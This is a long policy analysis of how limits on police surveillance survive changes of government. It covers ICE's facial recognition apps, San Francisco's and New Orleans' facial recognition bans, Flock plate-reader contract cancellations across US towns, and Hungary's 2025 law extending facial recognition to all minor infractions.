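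Agents have also scanned people who were protesting or watching them work. In June 2026 Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin acknowledged at a congressional hearing that his department had used facial recognition on protesters. The department had identified people at a protest in New Jersey who had also been at protests in Oregon, according to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026). In Minnesota and Maine, people observing ICE reported that agents photographed their faces and number plates, and often knew their names and where they lived.

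The administration denies that it has a database of protesters. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital privacy, calls the denial a matter of semantics, because the app needs stored pictures to compare people with. Information about observers may also reach the border. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes court records from Maine that show how CBP can use ICE's data on a person to screen travellers.

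DHS told NPR that its methods are constitutional and that ICE uses technology "while respecting civil liberties and privacy interests". The app's stated purpose is to identify non-citizens whom the government can deport. There is a reasonable case for a quick check, since it can help agents release citizens sooner and make them less likely to mistakenly arrest someone with a similar name. But this doesn't explain why the department needs to keep a citizen's photograph for 15 years after clearing them.

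### Giving the app to local police

Local police can enforce immigration law on ICE's behalf under 287(g) agreements. In November 2025 CBP released Mobile Identify, an app for these police, but it was available only until December, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' summary of the proposed *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act*.

A second app, the ICE Task Force Module, became publicly known in June 2026, when 404 Media obtained the department's privacy threshold analysis of it. When an officer scans a face, the app searches more than 250 million government records and displays either an instruction not to detain or arrest the person, or a code the officer can use to get more information from ICE. About 1,300 police agencies take part in the programme that the app appears to serve. The document gives a launch date of 24 September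 2025, so some agencies may have been using the app for months before the public heard of it.

Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project told NPR it was unclear whether officers need any grounds for suspicion before scanning someone. Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that local police have no training in immigration decisions (Cox, 2026, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*).

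A future administration could withdraw the app fairly easily, because every search goes through federal systems. The end of Mobile Identify after about a month suggests that such a withdrawal is feasible. But a photograph an officer took while scanning someone in September 2025 is due to stay in a DHS system until September 2040, after three more presidential elections.

### What the courts and Congress could do

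A court ruling now gives one of the directive's rules some constitutional support. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed over a check fraud he did not commit. The judge ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). According to the complaint, the detective ignored the police department's own policy of treating matches only as leads.

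A new president can't revoke a constitutional limit by signing an order. But the ruling is an early decision by one trial judge in a case about local police, so it doesn't bind courts elsewhere. American law also makes it much harder to sue a federal agent for damages than a local detective. And the ruling concerns arrests, so it doesn't stop an agent from scanning a face or the department from keeping the picture.

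Democrats in Congress have proposed two bills that go further. Thompson's bill would allow the apps only at ports of entry and make DHS remove them from its devices everywhere else. DHS would also have to disable them on other agencies' devices and destroy the pictures and fingerprints of citizens that the apps had already collected. The ICE Out of Our Faces Act would ban immigration officers from acquiring or using facial recognition, according to EPIC (2026). Both bills limit capability as well as use. But a president who wants to keep the apps can veto either bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto.

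### If the directive had been a statute

Biden's officials could issue the directive without a vote, and Trump's could drop it the same way. An act of Congress would have been harder to remove. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025, but they didn't have the 60 senators that most bills need, so repeal would probably have required some Democratic votes. It would also have been clear whether the rule was still in force, because removing an act from a website has no legal effect. But Republicans already held the House in September 2023, so Biden may have had no realistic chance of passing such an act.

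The wording would have mattered as well. Suppose Congress had enacted the directive's five rules exactly as they stood.

| Rule | Likely effect on Mobile Fortify |
|---|---|
| Test for bias | ICE would have needed test results. House Democrats say it deployed the app while the app was still in beta testing |
| Let citizens opt out, except in law enforcement | None, because ICE would rely on the exception |
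| No enforcement action on a match alone | Agents could not lawfully treat a match as definitive |
| No targeting of protected activity and no wide-scale monitoring | A stronger case for protesters, but DHS could argue that each scan concerns one person |
| Review and approve new technologies | DHS could not have abolished the review, though its own officials would still have run it |

The rule against acting on a match alone would have helped most, but a scan can still influence whether an agent questions or releases a child, as Biometric Update points out, even if no arrest follows. The review requirement might have been weaker than it looks. Congress made privacy impact assessments compulsory for many federal systems in 2002, yet DHS officials decided that old assessments could cover a new app. If a statute leaves such decisions to the department, someone outside the department, such as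 a court or an independent regulator, needs to be able to challenge them. None of the five rules would have limited the 15-year retention.

Congress required the biometric checks at the border, but the department itself wrote the directive that limited them. A new administration could therefore drop the limits on its own but would need Congress to end the checks.

Even Thompson's bill would leave the Traveler Verification Service and IDENT running for border use. If a later Congress repealed the law, ICE would need only a new app to reconnect agents' phones to those systems. Agents had the first app within about five months of the inauguration.

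## City and state rules in the United States: facial recognition bans and number-plate cameras

American cities and states usually put their surveillance rules in ordinances and statutes, so loosening one normally takes a public vote. That should make it easier to tell whether a rule has survived than it is with the Department of Homeland Security's directive, whose status is still unclear. But city police can have another police force or a private network run a search for them, and a rule about the city's own equipment may not cover that.

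### San Francisco's ban and Proposition E

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to prohibit its own departments from using facial recognition, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*. The ordinance partly limited what departments were able to do, because they could not even possess the software. In December 2019 the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, relaxed the ban with an amending ordinance, *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology*. Departments may now keep a device with built-in facial recognition, such as a phone that unlocks when it detects its owner's face, if they need it for other work, can't delete the function and don't use it. Only an instruction to staff prevents them from running a search on such a device.

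Voters made a bigger change in March 2024, when they approved Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed had put on the ballot. She had also been mayor when the ban passed. Until then, the police needed the board's approval to acquire a new surveillance technology. Now they can use one for up to a year before they submit a policy, and can continue afterwards unless the board votes to disapprove. Proposition E also amended the San Francisco Police Department's *Public Safety Camera Ordinance* so that the police chief can put up street cameras after a community meeting. Previously the Police Commission, a civilian oversight body, had to agree.

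Proposition E left the ban on facial recognition in the city's code but exempted police drones and the new street cameras from the chapter that contains it. *Police Department Policies and Procedures*, the Ballot Simplification Committee's official summary for voters, says these drones and cameras could include facial recognition. Mission Local (2024) reported that the City Attorney's Office also thought the measure would create a loophole.

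The code can also be read the opposite way, at least for cameras. The ban applies "notwithstanding" the other provisions of its chapter, including the exemption. A second exemption for cameras, in another chapter, refers to their installation, not to the software that police run on them. Drones are a harder case because the San Francisco Department of Elections' *Proposition E* (2024) exempts them again in a new chapter that overrides conflicting ordinances. That chapter also makes police technology subject to the city's privacy policies, so opponents of face-scanning drones would still have an argument. No court seems to have decided the question.

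The reversed order of approval is already in use. In 2026 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors considered a policy on electronic tracking devices that the police were already piloting and could keep using unless the board said no. The police have also put up the first street cameras under the new rules, in the Mission District, according to Xpress Magazine. Drones have met more resistance, and in September 2026 the Police Commission postponed a decision on a new drone policy until 14 October, according to the local news site 48 Hills.

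Proposition E openly loosened the rules, and a change of government did not cause it. The change is also hard to reverse for nearly three years, because the board needs eight of its eleven votes to amend the measure until 1 January 2027. After that, a simple majority is enough.

Some officers had already found a way around the ban. By 2024 San Francisco police had asked outside agencies to run at least five face searches, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition*. The ban excuses departments that receive results they did not request, which implies that requesting them is a breach. None of the five searches produced a match, and the police reported them to the board, according to the technology blog Techdirt. Police in Austin, Texas, received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force after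 their city's 2020 ban, and some apparently produced matches.

### New Orleans and Project NOLA

New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020. A month earlier, a local news site had revealed that the police were using it despite years of denials, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition*. In July 2022 the council reversed the ban at the request of Mayor LaToya Cantrell, who had been in office when it passed. Police could now use the technology in some investigations, but not as a "surveillance tool", and had to report to the council every quarter.

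Meanwhile, officers were getting help from Project NOLA, a non-profit founded and run by Bryan Lagarde, a former police detective. It has about 5,000 cameras, more than 200 of which can recognise faces. Biometric Update reports that from early 2023 to April 2025, the network sent an alert to officers' phones whenever one of these cameras matched a passer-by to its watchlist. At least 34 arrests followed. The police reported none of them to the council, either directly or in their quarterly filings.

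A ban on buying the software would have made little difference, because the police did not buy it. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, explains that the police had no contract with Project NOLA, and that individual officers dealt with it by phone, text and email. Project NOLA owns the system and decides who goes on the watchlist. Because it is a private body, many of the public records and privacy laws that apply to the police do not cover it. The city did have one means of control, because the police could have refused to let Project NOLA install cameras on city property.

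The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 as the Washington Post prepared to publish its findings. The pause first covered the district that includes the French Quarter and then the whole city, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. Police still used the cameras in May, when ten men escaped from the city's jail. Kirkpatrick then asked the council to legalize live alerts. Biometric Update reports that she cited the jailbreak, after which Project NOLA tracked one of the men by his face, and the terrorist attack on Bourbon Street that January.

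*Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) describes a proposed ordinance that would have authorised the system. The council delayed its vote several times that summer and again in September (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025), and eventually declined to pass the ordinance.

Police kept using the network anyway. Emails obtained by a privacy researcher show that officers sent photographs of suspects to Project NOLA in November 2025, seven months after the pause. Lagarde told one detective that he had reactivated her account. The police department dismissed the researcher's complaints, saying that such requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), accepts that he has no proof of use after November but thinks it likely.

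The New Orleans council openly loosened its facial recognition ban in 2022, but the police evaded the ordinance by using live alerts. They later asked the council for permission and did not get it, so the ordinance stayed in force even though officers had ignored one of its main limits. In August 2026 the council voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). Quarterly reports on facial recognition had not worked because the police chose what to put in them.

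### Virginia's short ban and Boston's longer one

Neither San Francisco nor New Orleans changed its mayor between restricting facial recognition and loosening the restriction. Virginia loosened its ban after a change of government. From July 2021 it barred local and campus police, but not the state police, from buying or using facial recognition unless the state legislature specifically authorised it. That November, Republicans won the governorship and the lower house from the Democrats, who kept the state senate. In 2022 the legislature replaced the ban with a statute that lets police use the technology for listed purposes, such as identifying a suspect, a missing person or a dead body.

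The new statute kept some limits. The software must be at least 98% accurate in federal tests, police may not use it to track people in public in real time, and a match can't serve as probable cause for a warrant. The live alerts in New Orleans would probably have been illegal in Virginia even under this looser law.

The legislature revised the law openly and with support from both parties. The timing suggests that the election mattered, but the revision might well have happened even if the Democrats had won. A Democratic senator, Scott Surovell, sponsored the bill, which could not have passed without votes from his party. The 2021 law had banned the technology only until the legislature authorised it, and police lobbied for that authorisation and got it within a year.

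Boston's ban has lasted longer. The council passed it in June 2020, and there is no sign that the city has repealed it, although the mayor's office has changed hands twice since. One reason is that the current mayor, Michelle Wu, wrote the ban as a councillor before becoming mayor in November 2021 (The Markup, 2021). The Boston police had also told the council that they weren't using facial recognition, so the ban did not take away a tool that officers relied on. A mayor who wanted to introduce facial recognition would be a harder test, but Boston has not yet had one.

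Boston's ban also has gaps. Wu's policy director confirmed to The Markup that Boston police might still have access to the technology through other agencies. The police chief in Northampton, a smaller Massachusetts city with its own ban, believed her officers could use results from outside agencies and businesses, although the ACLU pointed out that the law contained no such exception. A city can't stop federal agents from scanning faces on its streets with Mobile Fortify.

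### How police share number-plate data

Number-plate cameras have produced a much larger test of limits on capability, because hundreds of towns have decided to get rid of them. Most of the disputes involve Flock Safety, a company in Atlanta with contracts with more than 5,000 police agencies, according to Michigan Public (2026). Flock had more than 120,000 cameras by August 2026, as Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) reported. A search of the network works like this:

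1. A roadside camera photographs a passing car. Software reads the plate and notes other features, such as the make.
2. The camera sends the record, with the time and place, to a database that Flock runs.
3. The local police choose which other agencies may search their records.
4. An officer in one of those agencies enters a plate number and types a reason. The database returns sightings from all the cameras that the officer has permission to search.

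A police force that joins Flock's network can look up a car in other states without paying for cameras there. This is Volokh's cost-lowering mechanism on a national scale. But a town's rules bind only its own officers. Hutto, Texas, stopped using Flock in September 2026 because partner agencies that searched its data did not have to follow its police department's policies.

According to The Record's *Flock cameras remained active in two cities*, immigration authorities had searched Flock's central database, and so had police looking for a woman who had self-administered an abortion. The city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had approved the cameras in February 2025, asked Flock to pause them that autumn because of these reports.

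For many towns, the change of government that mattered was therefore the one in Washington. They had joined the number-plate camera network for help with stolen cars and violent crime, and their own rules did not change in January 2025. But the new administration wanted the data for deportations, and it could get them through the network in several ways, including through friendly local police.

Some states forbid this kind of sharing. In Illinois, a state audit in 2025 found that Flock had given drivers' data to federal authorities in breach of state law. California bars its police from sharing plate data with agencies outside the state. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) reports that the city council in Mountain View, California, voted unanimously in February 2026 to end its contract after discovering unauthorised access to its data. 404 Media's *Cities Are Covering Flock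 Cameras With Trash Bags* reports that Dayton, Ohio, shared data for immigration enforcement, apparently by accident, and spent $30,000 on an audit of how police used the cameras. These cases show that a state can forbid sharing and not find out for months that it is happening, but they don't show how often police comply, because officials usually ordered the checks after something had gone wrong.

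Requiring officers to type a reason for each search has not prevented personal misuse either. Fortune (2026) reports that a Washington Post investigation in August 2026 found more than 50 officers whom authorities had accused, charged or convicted over misuse of plate readers. Some had tracked former partners. In Reynoldsburg, Ohio, an internal investigation found that one officer had done so more than 40 times. A single search can show where somebody parks at night, so an audit that catches misuse only after dozens of searches may come too late to protect the person being tracked.

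That month Flock cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven, at least in some places, and introduced a tool to flag suspicious searches. Axios reports that the company was making the tool mandatory for all customers, while Michigan Public's *Communities across Michigan move to ditch Flock cameras* (2026) describes it as opt-in. The shorter default is the more important change, because it reduces how much data anyone can search, whatever reason they enter. But it is company policy, so Flock could lengthen the period again without a vote in any legislature.

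Flock defends its cameras by saying they helped with about a million police investigations and helped find about 10,000 missing people in a year. That is roughly eight investigations per camera, though "helped" could mean anything from solving a murder to confirming what a detective already knew. Many critics took their concerns to their city councils, as Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, had told them to do (he is quoted in OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026), a report about people sawing through the poles).

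### Towns that cancelled

The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm that is suing two cities over plate readers, reports that 284 local governments cancelled their plate-reader contracts or let them lapse between the start of 2025 and 22 October 2026. Another campaign group, Secure Justice, counted 90 departures from the plate-reader company Flock in August 2026 alone, four times as many as in July, according to the technology site TechSpot. Opposition came from both parties. Lago Vista, Texas, which Donald Trump won by 20 points in 2024, ended its contract by a unanimous vote.

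The total of 284 overstates how many places have already lost their cameras. It includes Richmond, Virginia, whose contract runs until July 2027, and a Texas county that cancelled before installing any. It leaves out cities that only paused their cameras or changed supplier. It is also small compared with Flock's 5,000 customers.

Who made the decision and how easily a successor could reverse it both vary from place to place. In Arvada, Colorado, the police chief announced the end of the programme, and a new chief might be able to restart it with little public debate. El Paso's council voted unanimously to shut down 150 cameras and to require council approval for any future ones. In Providence, Rhode Island, the council voted on 3 December 2026 to prohibit police use of Flock cameras, but the mayor has promised a veto, according to The Providence Focal's *Providence City Council Bans Flock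 License Plate Readers* (2026).

Some cities stopped using number-plate cameras because of state action. Plano, Texas, disabled its cameras after the governor ordered state agencies to stop funding the technology. In Florida, Panama City and Live Oak ended their contracts after the state banned the cameras from land beside state roads. State officials can remove many cameras quickly this way, but a new governor could restore the funding just as quickly, and the towns that stopped for lack of funds never decided against the cameras themselves.

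In September 2026, the city council of New Bedford, Massachusetts, passed a temporary ordinance to keep the city's Flock cameras off while it worked on rules for their use (Lennon, 2026, *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown*). In San Francisco, by contrast, police can use a new technology for a year before the Board of Supervisors sees a policy.

### Cameras that kept running

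Cameras sometimes kept running after a city cancelled its contract. Flock owns the cameras and supplies them as part of a subscription, and cities often could not turn them off themselves.

- In Eugene, Oregon, officials told Flock to turn off 57 cameras in October 2025. A resident noticed in December that the public portal was still recording traffic, and it showed nearly 8,500 vehicles over the previous 30 days.
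- In Cambridge, Flock's technicians installed two new cameras a few weeks after the council had ordered the existing 16 off. The company had failed to cancel an old work order. A Flock lobbyist said that nobody had accessed any data, and the city ended the contract.
- In Evanston, Illinois, the company reportedly reinstalled cameras that the city had ordered it to switch off. Officials covered them with plastic bags.
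- In Grass Valley, California, the police took the cameras down themselves and Flock put some back. The company blamed an automated system that had treated the missing cameras as faulty, according to TechSpot.

Plymouth, Minnesota, went furthest to make sure its cameras were off. Its council voted on 22 September 2026 to stop using Flock's number-plate cameras, after police relying on them wrongly stopped a local journalist, Joel Feder, and his wife. The police suspended their Flock accounts the next morning. Feder recounts in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (2026) that the police chief sent staff to unplug the cameras when the company had not replied after more than a week. A month after the vote, the cameras were still on their poles.

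Closing the accounts stopped Plymouth's officers from searching, but a camera that still has power can keep adding records that other agencies can search. The city could be confident that it was no longer collecting data only after the chief unplugged the cameras. Cities may also face legal difficulties if they disable the cameras themselves. Flock objected when officials in Verona considered removing its cameras without the company, according to emails obtained by 404 Media.

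These failures look more like poor administration than a plan to defy elected councils, and no such failures have been reported for most of the 284 cancellations. But a city that rents its cameras can't fully enforce a decision to remove them. It needs a contract that sets a deadline for the company to switch them off, and someone to check that the company has done so.

### What remained, and what replaced the cameras

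Much less is known about what happens to the data after cameras are removed. With 30-day retention, a plate that a camera read on its last day would remain searchable for another month unless the company deleted it sooner. Any record that an outside agency had already copied into a case file could last much longer, and the town has no practical way to get it back. South Windsor, Connecticut, was unusual in voting to purge the data as well as remove the cameras.

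Nor does one town's removal stop the recording of its residents elsewhere. The table shows what followed several decisions in 2026.

| Place | Decision | What remained or came next |
|---|---|---|
| Newburgh, New York (city) | Ended its Flock contract | The neighbouring town, also called Newburgh, still uses the cameras |
| Denver, Colorado | Cut off Flock | Axon, a rival company, supplies plate readers under new rules on retention and federal sharing |
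| Englewood, Colorado | Ended its Flock contract | The council also rejected Axon cameras |
| Albany, California | Let its Flock contract expire | The city voted against cameras from Motorola |
| El Paso, Texas | Shut down 150 cameras | New cameras need the council's approval |

Denver dropped Flock in February and had turned to Axon by August, so within about six months it went from limiting its surveillance capability back to relying on rules about how that capability is used. The new rules may be better than the old ones, but the city again has a working system whose limits a later council could loosen. Englewood and Albany made a clearer choice by also refusing the replacement.

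If a city has no cameras, subscriptions also let a later council get them sooner. The company provides the equipment, so the council needs little more than a contract and an annual budget. It may also come under pressure to sign a contract after a serious crime. Austin ended its Flock contract in June 2025, and in May 2026 its mayor, Kirk Watson, said the technology could have helped police find three suspects in a citywide shooting spree sooner.

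Each departure can also encourage others, because it leaves the remaining customers with fewer cameras to search. Richmond's mayor gave this as a reason for leaving, calling the system "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it. If enough neighbours leave, a new council that wants the cameras back would get less for its money than the previous one did.

New Hampshire allows number-plate cameras but limits how long police can keep the data. Police must delete a plate record within three minutes unless it matches an active alert, according to Breached.company, a security news site. Flock's new default is seven days. The cameras can still spot a stolen car as it passes, but nobody can look up where an ex-partner drove last week. If a new legislature repealed the rule, police would start with three minutes of records and have to build a longer history from there.

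## Hungary: a facial recognition law widened by one government and inherited by the next

In March 2025 Viktor Orbán's governing majority took two days to pass a law loosening Hungary's limits on facial recognition. The limits were set by an act of parliament, which should have made them harder to loosen than a police policy or a departmental directive. Orbán lost power the following spring, and his successor, Péter Magyar, inherited both the facial recognition search system and the looser law.

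### The photo register and the old limit

The government decided in 2013 to create a central register of facial profiles, and searches began in March 2016. Software makes the profiles from photographs the state already has, such as those on identity cards, passports and driving licences. The act behind the register, the Hungarian Parliament's *az arcképelemzési nyilvántartásról és az arcképelemző rendszerről* (2015), defines a profile as what engineers call a template, and specifies that nobody can reconstruct the picture from it. The state also keeps the original photographs, which limits the protection this gives.

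To identify somebody, the police can send a picture to the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences, which runs a retrospective facial recognition search. Hungary regulated these searches better than Britain does in one respect. The Hungarian act lists the purposes of the register and the bodies that may ask for a search, while British police search passport photographs under general powers that don't mention faces.

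The list included crimes and the more serious *infractions*, minor offences that Hungarian law treats separately from crimes. Before 2025, the police could use facial recognition for an infraction only if it was punishable by custody, according to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*, so they could not use it to identify someone for jaywalking.

### Two days in March 2025

Six members of the governing parties submitted a bill to change this at 8.58 on the morning of Monday 17 March, according to an English translation of the Hungarian Parliament's *Amending Act LV of 2018 on the right of assembly* (2025). The Justice Committee met at 10.05 with the bill on its agenda. Members then approved an extraordinary procedure that scheduled the debate and final vote for the next day, as Portfolio's *Orbán's Fidesz party submits bill to ban Pride march* (2025) reported. The bill passed on 18 March with support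 from two parties outside the government, Mi Hazánk and Jobbik, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026).

The law's main purpose was to stop Pride marches. Since 2021, Hungary's child protection act had prohibited showing homosexuality or gender change to under-18s. The new law, the Hungarian Parliament's *a gyülekezési jogról szóló 2018. évi LV. törvénynek a gyermekek védelmével összefüggő* (2025), added section 13/A to the assembly act, which bans any gathering that breaks that prohibition or displays the essence of the forbidden content. Organising such a gathering became an infraction, as did taking part in one after the police had said on the spot that it was prohibited. The fine could reach 200,000 forints (about €500), and offenders could not work it off through community service.

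An infraction punishable only by a fine fell below the old threshold for facial recognition, so the same act removed the threshold:

- The register's purposes now include preventing, stopping and detecting infractions of any kind, and holding the offenders responsible.
- Courts and infraction authorities may request a search with any picture that they hold or have recorded themselves.
- Four Hungarian words meaning "also punishable by custody" disappear from a heading.

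None of the act's eleven sections provides for a camera, a database or new software. For facial recognition, the act changed only the reasons for which the institute could search the existing register. In Volokh's example, voters who dislike paying for cameras can block facial recognition until the cameras are installed. Hungarian legislators had no such cost to object to, because the state had paid for the register years earlier. The facial recognition changes took effect on 15 April 2025, four weeks after the vote.

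Parliament also amended the constitution that April to rank child protection above every other constitutional right except the right to life, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026). The amendment made a challenge in the Hungarian courts harder. In November 2025 the Justice Committee refused to put an opposition bill repealing the March act on parliament's agenda (the Hungarian Parliament's *Értesítés tárgysorozatba vételre vonatkozó döntésről* (2025)).

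### What happened at the two marches

Critics feared that the police would identify marchers from a distance and fine them by post. bne IntelliNews' *Opposition lights smoke flares, sings Soviet anthem in parliament* reported warnings of Chinese-style surveillance that would reduce the need for visible police crackdowns.

The police banned Budapest Pride in June 2025 and a smaller march in the southern city of Pécs that October, but both marches went ahead. An estimated 200,000 to 300,000 people marched in Budapest, a record, according to *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). About 10,000 marched in Pécs, according to ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026). ECNL also reports that people saw facial recognition vans at both events. Human Rights Watch states that police used facial recognition at both marches but that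 nobody was fined.

The organisers fared worse. Prosecutors charged Gergely Karácsony, the mayor of Budapest, in January 2026 and Géza Buzás-Hábel, who had organised the Pécs march, in February. Both faced up to a year in prison. Prosecutors did not need facial recognition to identify either man, since both had organised their marches in public.

Much less is known about what the software did. Neither ECNL nor Human Rights Watch gives a number of searches, and a van in the street doesn't show whether anyone compared the faces it filmed with the national register, or how soon. The technology may have worked despite the lack of fines. Under the act, a marcher committed the new infraction only by staying after an express police warning, and a face match can't show that somebody in a crowd of 200,000 heard one. Fining all 200,000 would also have taken more than 33,000 hours if an official had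 needed ten minutes to check each match and issue the fine.

Some people may have stayed at home because they expected the cameras to identify them. Turnout was a record, but nobody knows how many more would have come without that threat. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (TASZ) knew of no fines in Budapest, but it still advised people going to the later Pécs march to read about the risks first (TASZ's *Pride betiltás* (2025)).

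### The EU's ban on real-time identification

Hungary also had to obey the EU's AI Act of 2024, which its parliament could not repeal. The act restricts police use of facial recognition, and its ban on real-time identification had applied since 2 February 2025, six weeks before the Hungarian vote.

The ban covers *real-time remote biometric identification* by or for law enforcement in places open to the public. A system is "remote" if it identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. It is "real-time" if it captures the face, compares it and identifies the person "without a significant delay". Short delays still count as real-time, so that the police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes.

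Police may use such a system only where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine terrorist threat
- to find or identify a suspect in a crime on the act's list of serious offences, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

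These exceptions apply only if a member state has passed a law that allows the use and sets detailed rules. The police then have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an urgent case they may start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if it is refused. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for.

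The AI Act treats searches after the event more leniently, classing the software as high-risk but not banning it. Police looking for a suspect must get approval within 48 hours, except when they use it to first identify a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal threat or a missing person. Under the timetable in the 2024 act, these duties would begin only in August 2026, and public authorities would have until 2030 to bring older systems into line.

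Member states do most of the enforcement. Each one names an authority to supervise the police systems, usually its data protection authority, and decides whether public bodies can be fined. Member states had to have authorities and penalties in place from 2 August 2025, five weeks after Budapest Pride. The European Commission directly supervises the makers of general-purpose models, but its main tool against a government that breaks the ban is an infringement case, which can take years.

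### Why lawyers disagreed about Hungary

ECNL, TASZ and a third group, Liberties, argued that the Hungarian changes amounted to real-time identification and breached the ban. They wrote to the Commission asking it to open a case, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*. If they were right about "real-time", the ban clearly applied, because the offences fell well below the four-year threshold. Attending a banned march carried a fine, and organising one carried one year in prison.

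The Hungarian text supports both sides. It lists stopping an infraction among the purposes of a search, which makes little sense unless the police can identify people while the infraction is happening. The police could also use a simplified, automated comparison, which would be faster than waiting for an expert. If an officer sends a picture from a van and gets a name a few minutes later, that identification probably falls within the AI Act's definition, even with the short delay.

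On the other hand, the Hungarian act doesn't mention live video or a watchlist. It lets an authority submit a picture it already has, as in an ordinary retrospective search. If the police had filmed the march and searched the footage a week later, the AI Act's ban would not have applied, and its duties for later searches had not yet begun. Data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would still have mattered, but neither flatly prohibits such a search.

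The two sides could therefore agree on what the AI Act says and still disagree about Hungary, because the answer depended on how soon after filming the police ran a search. A rule that depends on this delay is hard to enforce unless an outsider can inspect the logs.

The Commission does not appear to have opened a case over the facial recognition changes. More than 40 organisations signed a letter urging it to investigate, but in 2026 ECNL still described Hungary's use of the technology as unchallenged. But the Commission had already taken Hungary to court over the 2021 child protection law, on which the Pride ban depended.

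### A new government and a lawful march

Magyar's party, Tisza, won 141 of the 199 seats on 12 April 2026, which gave it the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution. Nine days later, before Magyar had taken office, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the 2021 law breached EU law. Wahl (2026) notes in *Hungary* that this was the first time the court had found a breach of the EU's founding values themselves.

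Police and prosecutors quickly changed their practice after that. On 27 May the organisers of Budapest Pride notified the police of their march, and the police accepted it within days. On 4 June prosecutors dropped the charges against Karácsony and Buzás-Hábel. The march went ahead on 27 June.

The 2025 ban was still law while all of this happened. Magyar said on 9 June that the police could have allowed the previous year's march under the existing rules, and that his government would amend the law if professional bodies or civil groups thought it necessary (RTL's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026)). His claim about 2025 is hard to reconcile with the law's text, which requires the police to ban a gathering if they have good grounds to think it falls under section 13/A. Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, had interpreted that section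 to mean that any appearance of homosexuality at a gathering made the gathering unlawful.

Six civil groups answered his offer nine days later by asking parliament to repeal the ban and the special rules on fines, and to immediately return automated facial recognition to its old scope. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026) lists the provisions, all of which are still in force. Hegyi (2026) wrote for TASZ in *A tiltakozás alapjog!* that the EU judgment had emptied section 13/A of its content, but that the section should not remain on the books even as a formality. He also pointed out that the police could still use facial recognition against peaceful protesters for infractions punishable only by a fine.

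### What parliament repealed in October

On 13 October 2026 parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the child protection law. The new wording protects under-18s from material that can "seriously impair" their development and no longer prohibits portraying homosexuality, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). Fidesz, Orbán's party, voted against the change. Euronews' *Elfogadta a parlament az új gyermekvédelmi törvényt* (2026) reported that the package also covered media content, advertising in public places and babies left in hospitals.

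None of these reports mentions the assembly act, the infractions act or the facial recognition act. Thorpe (2026), in *The Hungarian parliament scraps Orbán’s anti-LGBTQ measures*, reported that activists welcomed the vote but called for changes to other Orbán-era laws. The power to search faces for any infraction therefore probably survived, but a long package can include amendments that reporters leave out, and parliament may have changed the law separately.

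| Provision | June 2026 | After the October vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on showing homosexuality to under-18s (child protection act, 2021) | On the books, but contrary to EU law | Removed |
| Ban on gatherings that break the child protection act (assembly act, 2025) | In force on paper, though police accepted Pride | No repeal reported |
| Fines for organising or joining such gatherings (infractions act, 2025) | In force | No repeal reported |
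| Facial recognition for all infractions (facial recognition act, 2025) | In force | No repeal reported |

Of the measures in the second and fourth rows, only the assembly ban depends on the child protection act. It borrows its content from that act, so parliament could make it largely harmless to Pride without amending the ban itself. If the ban is still in force, it now refers to material that seriously harms children. A hostile government might try to stretch that phrase to cover a Pride march, though the EU judgment would make that harder. The facial recognition power covers any infraction, including a traffic offence by a protester who steps off the pavement, and the October vote would have left it unchanged.

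### Faster to loosen than to restore

Parliament voted to remove the old limit on facial recognition the day after the bill appeared, and the looser rule took effect four weeks later. Magyar's government removed the provisions behind the Pride ban 157 days after taking office. By June 2026 the wider search power had been in force for fourteen months, and there is still no sign of its repeal.

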